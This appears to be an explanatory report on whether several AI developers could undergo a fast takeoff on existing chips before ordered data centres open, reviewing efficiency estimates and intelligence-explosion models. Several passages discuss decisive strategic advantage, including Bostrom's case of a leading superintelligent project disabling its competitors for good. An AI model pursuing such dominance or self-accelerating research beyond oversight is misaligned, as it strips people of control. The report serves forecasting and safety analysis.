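# Fast AI takeoff among several developers before planned compute arrives

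## The scenario, its three conditions and the terms it uses

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. Writers disagree on how long a takeoff would last, how many developers would go through it together, and how much it would depend on new computer chips. In one version, the takeoff is over within about a year, several developers go through it within months of each other, and the data centres they have ordered are still under construction when it ends.

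Suppose four AI laboratories have each ordered chips and data centres that are due to come online around 2029. In the spring of 2027, one of them finds a more efficient way to train its models and, on machines it already has, produces a system that can do most of the work of its own research staff. A second laboratory arrives at the same method in the summer, partly from rumour and partly from its own experiments, and the other two have it by the autumn. By early 2028, all four run systems far more capable than any human researcher, while the data centres they ordered for 2029 are still under construction.

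An argument along these lines appeared in early 2025 in a forum discussion of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. thezvi's *Stargate AI-1*, a newsletter post from the same period, quotes Yusuf Mahmood describing Stargate as a $500 billion project due for completion by 2029. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a strong model, apparently on a small budget, and people on the forum asked what use hardware for 2029 would be if capability had become that cheap.

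### Three conditions

Three things have to hold together. The jump in capability must need little new *compute*, the field's word for computing power. Several developers must make the jump in close succession. And the takeoff must be over before the *scheduled compute* runs, meaning the chips and data centres that developers have ordered or begun to build but cannot yet use. (The chips a developer can use today are its *installed compute*.)

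If the jump needs a great deal of new compute, the hardware supply limits the speed of progress and the takeoff is probably slow. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, describes such a world. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now, so repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. In that case, ordering compute for 2029 was wise, and a laboratory that didn't may never catch up.

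The outcome is *unipolar* if only one developer makes the jump, or makes it long before the rest. The compute the others ordered for 2029 then matters only if the leader leaves them free to use it. The outcome is *multipolar* if several independent actors hold comparable AI capability.

If the takeoff is still under way when the new data halls open, developers can use the scheduled compute during it, and the size of each developer's order helps determine who leads. This condition can partly fail, because large programmes open in stages. *Slowdown After 2028* expects 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 alone. Even the 2029 date is hard to pin down. OpenAI has announced that it met its goal of ten gigawatts of AI infrastructure well ahead of that year, but Siegler, in *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, accuses the company of doing so by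 redefining the goal.

The scenario depends on the threshold for *transformative capability*, defined here as AI able to do most AI research or most remote professional work. This is a lower bar than some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. It also proposes a warning sign close to the threshold used here, which is that forecasters who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI research matters more here than other professional work because AI that does it might speed up its own improvement. The extreme case is a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining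 acceleration of AI progress with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers.

### How fast is fast

In this report, a *fast takeoff* lasts between a few weeks and about a year, less time than it takes to build a large data centre. Writers use the term for very different lengths of time.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied much of the vocabulary, measures takeoff from the point when a machine matches an ordinary adult's general ability to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Between the two is the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days (extended to weeks in the next chapter), moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook,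 reserves "fast" for days or even hours and calls gradual improvement over months or years "slow". A nine-month takeoff is therefore fast by the definition above, moderate for Bostrom and slow for CeSIA, and much of the apparent disagreement about fast takeoff comes from such differences in definition.

CeSIA also separates speed from continuity, meaning whether capability rises along a predictable curve or in surprising jumps. A takeoff can be both fast and smooth. The four laboratories above might get their result from one surprising idea or from thirty small ones that accumulate over a winter. Either would fit the scenario, provided the total gain is large and the chips are already installed.

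### Bostrom's comparison

According to Bostrom, the number of winners to expect depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far the second project is behind the first when the takeoff begins. With a six-month lead, the first project would finish a two-week takeoff before the second starts, but the same lead hardly matters if the takeoff lasts twenty years.

To gauge realistic gaps, Bostrom estimated how many months separated the United States and the Soviet Union in developing six technologies. The gap was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. He thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI, since they need no new physical facilities, and secrecy can preserve a gap in them for years. For example,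 British government cryptographers knew the two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but academics didn't find them until 1976 and 1978. He also expected some minimum gap, because a project that has chosen the worse of two approaches may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely.

From this he concluded that two projects are "highly unlikely" to be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thought that a moderate takeoff could involve one project or several, and that a slow one would very probably involve several in parallel. He calls a takeoff fast only if it lasts weeks at most, so most of the takeoffs considered here fall in the moderate range, which he left open. His data also support the multipolar case more than his conclusion suggests, because three of the six gaps are four months or shorter. But six Cold War races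 are weak evidence in either direction, and all six required heavy engineering.

Bostrom also argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if its takeoff overlapped with another's. Suppose that a takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that the leader starts six months before the next project. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover in month 15. For three months, the leader has strong superintelligence while the follower has a system that still depends mostly on human engineers. Bostrom thought this would let the leader disable its competitors for good.

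On the same timetable, the multipolar scenario requires a rival to pass the crossover before the leader finishes in month 12. The leader covers the steep final stretch from the crossover to the finish in three months, so the rival must be less than three months behind. A rival two months behind, for example, would reach the crossover in month 11. It would still be less advanced than the leader when the leader finished, and whether that gap is dangerous depends on how fast progress is in the final stretch.

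A developer's lead can be measured in time or in capability. A *calendar lead* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A *capability lead* is how far ahead the leader is at one moment, in benchmark score or in effective compute (a measure that combines hardware with software efficiency). In Bostrom's example, the calendar lead stays at six months throughout, while the capability lead is modest during the slow climb and enormous at the end.

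### What a lead would have to achieve

*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. This is a high bar. The United States was the only country with the fission bomb for four years and did not take over the world, though people still argue about whether it could have. Some commenters debated this on *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

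In that discussion, one participant argued that a project need not outproduce everyone else, because controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as its larger armies, might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that at 10,000 times it would have a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without change that fast, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

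Christiano's multiples shrink as the starting budget grows. A tenfold gain gives a developer that already spends $100 billion a year what a thousandfold gain gives the billion-dollar team. But a leader needs a larger multiple if its rivals hold similar systems, because they are neither surprised nor defenceless. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has described a less dramatic route to dominance, which it calls decisive economic advantage. In this route, an early lead in AGI becomes permanent because capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another and the gap widens over time. A takeoff could therefore end with several capable developers, and one of them could still become dominant some years later.

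### Four combinations

Speed and the number of winners are separate questions, which gives four possible pairings.

In the classic picture, takeoff is fast and has one winner. A single project builds a single AI, which then improves itself until it surpasses everyone else. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as the original view of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The usual reply, which Kokotajlo had heard many times, is that takeoff will be slow and have several winners. Sudden jumps in technology are historically rare, so on this view many AI projects will advance at once and stay close together.

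Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that even a slow takeoff could give one faction a decisive advantage. By a slow or "soft" takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said one of the argument's main steps had an important flaw, proposed a repaired version and revised his overall view.

The remaining pairing is a fast takeoff with several winners, which is the least likely one on Bostrom's comparison. CeSIA also expects speed to favour a single winner, because the first system to make rapid progress could outrun the others before they respond. Several developers can win a fast takeoff only if the time separating them is shorter than its steepest part. This could happen if laboratories working from the same public knowledge reach the key method independently at almost the same time.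 It could also happen through copying, if the *diffusion delay* is short. The diffusion delay is the time between one developer making a software gain and a rival having an equivalent one. Developers can shorten it by *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CeSIA observes that laboratories today often adopt each other's techniques quickly, but a developer that believed it was in a takeoff would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

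### Compute, and how software stretches it

Developers use compute mainly to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Training runs are long and can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Experiments are mostly much smaller, and developers use them to find out which methods are worth a long training run. They run finished models for customers and, increasingly, for their own staff. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, using about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that the leading models of 2024 took about 100,000 newer chips and perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Training is only part of the reason developers build more computing capacity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* attributes the company's search for more capacity to growing demand for AI.

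A jump counts as cheap only if it is cheap in all three uses. If a new method trains a brilliant system for little money but each copy needs a whole hall of machines to run, the developer can run only a handful of copies as researchers and must wait until 2029 to run more. In the favourable case, which Bostrom called a hardware overhang, there is already enough computing power when the software arrives to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He also allowed for the unfavourable case, in which the first human-level system comes from a large project using expensive supercomputers that nobody can cheaply multiply.

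*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that needs a fifth as much compute raises efficiency fivefold. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer with 100,000 chips finds such a method, its effective compute rises to that of 500,000 chips under the old method, without any new chips. A rival with 300,000 chips that still uses the old method falls behind. Once the rival learns the new method, it regains the lead, with the equivalent of 1.5 million chips.

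*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, then rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the factor of 3 remains, and the fivefold gain in the example would take about 18 months. The four laboratories need a gain at least that valuable in a few months, on the machines they already have.

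## How capability can rise without new hardware

Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold, the rate used above, to about sixtyfold. At the highest rate, ordinary progress would give the four laboratories their fivefold gain in less than five months instead of 18, so they would hardly need a breakthrough. The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different things, and the highest ones include gains that the first laboratory to make the jump can't use.

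### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure a gain in efficiency by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. Few people run this comparison directly at large scale, because it means paying to train a large model with an outdated method. Most estimates instead use the release dates, scores and training compute of existing models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text. It fits scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training data, and accounts for improvement in methods over time. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The familiar figure of a 3-fold efficiency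 gain each year comes from this result. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes gains from anything developers do to the model afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. One of the same researchers accepts this criticism in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, and concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

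Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered newer models and a wider range of skills. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale that puts the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On this scale, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

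Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family share the same algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

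That figure depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives a k of 0.12 and a decline by a factor of 20 a year, because if compute matters less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Across all three families, the estimates range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Scher divided a combined index of ten benchmarks into levels. For each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through the list. In the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average using his subjective weights gives a factor of about 60, and individual levels range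 from 2 to 30,000.

One critic thought the result came from including two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which make almost any other model look efficient. Scher reran the numbers without them. The median stayed at 16 but the average fell to 44, so only the median looks fairly robust. After weighing other studies, his best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

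All of these figures describe training, but a developer also has to run its models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about 3 each year.

### Catching up is cheaper than leading

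MIRI measured what it calls *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some developer has reached it. This is weak evidence of how little compute a developer would need to reach a capability that no one has reached before, and the scenario depends on at least one laboratory doing that.

Distillation accounts for much of the difference. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, though the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. As Epoch AI points out, a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations can use distillation to make smaller versions of its model, but not to reach a higher capability with the same 10²⁵. Followers also benefit from knowing that the goal is possible, and some of the leader's methods may have leaked.

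Scher includes distilled models because trailing laboratories use them. He also scores reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their highest effort without counting the extra compute they need to run. Both choices are reasonable for estimating how soon a second or third laboratory could have enough compute to match the first, but they make the first laboratory's progress appear to need much less compute than it does.

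The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, which excludes models known to be distilled, gives an estimate more relevant to this scenario. Frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). At that rate, a gain of 0.55 units would take nearly two years (range 1 to 5.5). That is slower than the normal pace, and the scenario requires a much faster one.

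### What has moved the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined whether leading developers are ahead because of better methods or more compute. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They used a regression to split the differences in score into four parts: training compute, the period of release (which captures methods everyone shares), the developer (the "secret sauce") and a remainder specific to each model.

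At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best model in the first part of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with about 5,000 times the training compute. The improvement was 2.5 in log-odds, the unit of the regression. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7, and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arose because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

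Better methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective over the whole period. That is a gain of about 3.5-fold per year, measured from the middle of the first part of the period to the middle of the last, and it is close to the older estimate of 3-fold.

Mertens and colleagues found a 61-fold difference in efficiency between Microsoft and a group of small developers. On the same coefficients, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were between 6 and 13 times as efficient as that group, with very wide margins of error for all but Google. So the companies most likely to lead a takeoff were within about a factor of two of one another. The gap between models from the same developer could be much larger. After adjusting for compute and date, the study found a 41-fold gap between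 a developer's efficient models (the 90th percentile) and its inefficient ones (the 10th), which Mertens and colleagues suggest may mean there is still a lot of efficiency left to find.

The study has two weaknesses. OpenAI and other companies don't publish the training compute of their large models, so the study uses outside estimates, although its main result holds without them. The second weakness is more serious here: the study leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while running. When the researchers added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

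Developments after the study's data ends also weaken its conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units higher on the scale described above, equal to a year of frontier progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the progress that the 2024 study had measured. They put the total gain at about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes cut it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 that multiplying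 the separate gains would give.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the *Transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If that trend holds up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the factor is 352. Developers also learned to balance model size and training data better, which cuts the compute needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

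The estimate extrapolates a long way from small models. The largest one tested had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the reconstructed total of 3,360 times is still 6.5 times too small to explain the 22,000. But if the estimate is even roughly right, developers in 2023 got more out of the Transformer than developers in 2018 partly because they trained larger models with it. Efficiency then seems to rise every year even if nobody invents anything, and that part of the rise stops when compute stops growing. For laboratories waiting until 2029 for new chips, ordinary progress could fall below 3 times a year.

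A new design whose benefit grows with scale would help developers greatly, because they could apply it at once to the 100,000 chips they already have. Finding one is harder, because a small experiment would show a small benefit or even a loss. A laboratory might therefore discard the idea or have to use much of its hardware to test it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a member of a University of Chicago group that surveyed past advances, reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

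Better data may be an easier route. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Researchers can find many such improvements through trial and error that takes little compute. However, the combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, and it came largely from choosing better pages from the same web, which can't go on forever. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps large models less, because they have the capacity to absorb poorer text as well.

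### Compute overhang and the case of reasoning training

A *compute overhang* exists when developers already have enough chips for some capability but nobody has found a method that produces it. Once a developer finds the method, capability can rise as fast as that developer can apply it. Bostrom's hardware overhang, described earlier, is the case where the spare chips can run a great many copies of the finished system.

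Today's laboratories are well placed to run many copies of the models they train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needed ten chips, a laboratory with 100,000 could run 10,000 copies of the model it had just trained. A method for making each copy much more capable is scarcer than the chips to run the copies.

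In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the earlier GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on two tests of mathematics and one of graduate-level science. Other developers soon had their own reasoning models.

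OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to train language models is the best recent example of a jump in frontier capability that didn't need a new generation of data centres, though it depended on years of expensive earlier work. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, explains that reinforcement learning began to work because ordinary language models had become good enough to solve some of the problems already. A weaker model almost never finds a correct answer, so training has few correct answers to reinforce. The same technique would probably have failed in 2019.

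Reasoning also shifted some of the demand for compute from training models to running them. A model that writes thousands of words before each answer occupies its chips for longer, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can run fewer copies at once. This hardly matters to a customer with one hard question, but it limits a laboratory that wants to run thousands of copies as AI researchers.

Progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues finds almost the same ratio, 1.95, although their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The acceleration they found began several months before o1, so reasoning training can't have caused all of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities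 accelerated?* adds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Another measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

This jump at most roughly doubled the speed of progress on certain skills, which is far short of a fast takeoff. It was possible because developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning and could increase that amount many times over by moving chips from other work. The jump may have used up this overhang. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had grown to fill the available compute. After that, scaling up reinforcement learning requires new chips, as scaling up pre-training does.

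### Byrnes's case for a much larger overhang

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes a far larger overhang exists. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he argued that superintelligence will come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, not from today's language models.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, but humanity produced language, science and industry without any such text to imitate. Byrnes concludes that the brain, and especially its cortex, uses a powerful learning method that is simple enough for researchers to discover. He expects AI built on this method to need very little training compute, so the chips already installed would be many times more than it needs.

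Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. A system that learns by imitating people becomes useful early, since even a poor imitation can draft a letter, but one that has to work everything out for itself does almost nothing of value until its learning method is nearly right. By then, Byrnes thinks, little research remains between an unimpressive prototype and superintelligence. If he is right, capability could jump quickly and with little extra compute, as the scenario requires. The jump might not happen at several developers, though, because Byrnes expects a sharp, local takeoff in which one small group reaches superintelligence first.

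I would not put much weight on the objection that someone should have found the method by now, which Epoch AI raises about cheap, powerful innovations in general. The same could have been said of the Transformer in 2016, and most of the field's money and staff now go to language models.

A better objection is that ideas which look good in small experiments often fail in large ones, so developers may need a lot of compute to recognise the right method. However, the evidence for this comes from neural networks that need large scale to work well, and Byrnes is describing systems that don't. Another objection is that new technologies usually start out crude. If the first brain-like systems are expensive and only somewhat useful, rivals will notice and copy them, and the ordered data centres may open before anyone perfects the method. Byrnes's answer, given above, is that these systems stay unimpressive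 until very late.

Barnett takes the danger of such a discovery seriously but calls the discovery itself speculative, and places reasoning models partway between ordinary progress and a new paradigm. That seems fair, because the brain shows that efficient general learning is possible but not that researchers are close to reproducing it, and nobody has yet built a brain-like system that competes with language models. Byrnes's argument is a good reason not to rule out a jump in capability that needs very little compute, but it gives little reason to expect one before 2029.

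### How large a discovery the scenario needs

The capability scale from the 2025 study makes it possible to compare discoveries of different sizes. With k at 0.168 and frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, an efficiency gain on fixed chips is worth roughly the following:

| Gain in training efficiency | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|
| 5 times (the method in the opening example) | 6 months |
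| 10 times (reasoning training, on some tests) | 8 months |
| 26 times | 1 year |
| 352 times (LSTM to Transformer, at the scale of 2023) | 21 months |
| 18,000 times | 3 years |

These conversions are rough. The Transformer figure comes from a different kind of test, and the figure in the last row ranges from about 4,000 to over 900,000 times depending on which Llama family k is taken from. The conversions still show that the fivefold gain in the opening example is enough only if the laboratories are already within about six months of transformative capability. A laboratory one year away needs a 26-fold gain, more than reasoning training provided.

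The most promising kind of discovery would improve existing models without another long pre-training run, be testable in small experiments, and leave the cost of running each copy about the same. Reasoning training improved existing models but made each copy more expensive to run. Better practice problems for reinforcement learning are a plausible next candidate, and Epoch AI suggests that they might sustain rapid progress even without more training compute. However, the three measures that accelerated after 2024 all lean towards programming and mathematics, and problems with checkable answers are scarcer in most other professional work.

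Two discoveries on record each brought a gain of ten times or more, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024, but only the second did so quickly on hardware that developers already had. Another gain of about ten times before 2029 is therefore quite plausible, though not something to count on in any particular year. A gain of that size would be enough for the scenario if the leading laboratories were already close to the threshold.

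Developers three years away would need a gain of about 18,000 times. That is nearly the whole improvement Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, when training compute also grew roughly 10 million times. Human researchers are very unlikely to repeat eleven years of progress in one year with a fixed supply of chips, so a gain that large depends on AI systems doing much of the research.

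## Whether AI-run research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose one of the four laboratories has a system that can do the work of its research staff, and its chips can run 10,000 copies. The copies find a way to run the same system on half as much compute. The laboratory can then run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or a better system instead. The larger workforce looks for further improvements, and each one it finds allows the laboratory to run more copies.

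Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, because developers can discover the easy ones, such as removing duplicate pages from the training text, only once. Research on fixed hardware speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and otherwise it slows down.

### The growth equation

Models of this loop build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

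growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of software)^β

λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, so that doubling the staff less than doubles the pace. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With human researchers, steady growth requires developers to keep hiring. When AI does the research, research effort rises as the software improves, and growth speeds up if this more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

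The *returns to software research* combine these effects in one number by measuring how many times software doubles when the total research done to date doubles. With returns of 1.2, the next doubling of software takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last one, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 11% less time. With returns of 0.8, it takes 2.4 times as much research, and the doubled workforce needs 19% longer. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1. Duplicated work makes both changes in time smaller.

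Returns below 1 don't rule out a fast takeoff, though. A laboratory that suddenly gains thousands of researchers works faster immediately, and it may make a lot of progress before the pace falls back.

### Starting from full automation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates the period after a developer fully automates its research. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as able as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so the amount of thinking that goes into research rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand the results. The simulation also assumes that extra effective compute keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years.

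Davidson and Houlden assumed that automation would at first multiply the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Their surveys of AI researchers gave higher figures, from 10 to 28, and a simple calculation gave 15. They chose a lower median partly because weaker systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

For the returns to software research, they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to 4, because efficient training also allows more capable models and because developers improve models after training. They then lowered it to 3 because the laboratory can't add compute for experiments, to 1.7 because it can't benefit from methods that need ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because many easy ideas will be gone by 2030. These adjustments involve a lot of guesswork.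 Leaving out either upward adjustment would put the median below 1.

The simulation also includes a ceiling, because software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden put it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research system. They assumed that training the AI takes 10²⁸ operations and estimated that a person's lifetime learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴. They also estimated that AI could learn far more efficiently than the brain. Returns fall steadily as software approaches the ceiling.

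The results gave a chance of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so fitting three years into one with a fixed stock of chips requires software to advance six times as fast as before. Three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, and another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3. Davidson and Houlden treat three years of progress as a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute, which equals only about two years of frontier progress on the capability scale used earlier.

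The feedback loop contributes little to the one-year figures. If software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, 60% of the speeds in the assumed range would exceed the required sixfold, and 17% would exceed the twentyfold needed for ten years of progress. These percentages are almost exactly the same as in the simulation. At the median settings, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress starts to slow again a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The loop matters more for short bursts. A constant speed would fit three years of progress into four months in 21% of cases, compared with 41% in the simulation.

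A takeoff of about a year therefore depends heavily on how much faster research goes with 900 times as much thinking but the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusions also held when they ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely.

### When AI can do only part of the work

The scenario requires AI that can do most AI research, but not necessarily all of it. Tadepalli (2026) models a laboratory with such AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard equation implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

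Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, *capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

An explosion needs AI's efficiency and capability both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work with less and less compute, but the research is still held up until humans finish theirs. With Tadepalli's baseline settings, a laboratory that has automated half of its tasks could raise its research output only about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. At 90% automation, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them and the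 number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Each of the two has its own returns to research, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated them from recent data and then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs:

| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
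| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The efficiency figure is a ratio of two growth rates. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient on tasks it could already do, while the staff of leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4, so efficiency grew only slightly faster than the research effort behind it.

The capability figure relies on time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs a human.

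That last step is fragile because it depends on the 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. None of these took longer than 18.5 hours, and research projects often last months. Including tasks of one hour or more in the fit would lower the baseline for capability from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. The draws came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and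 in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

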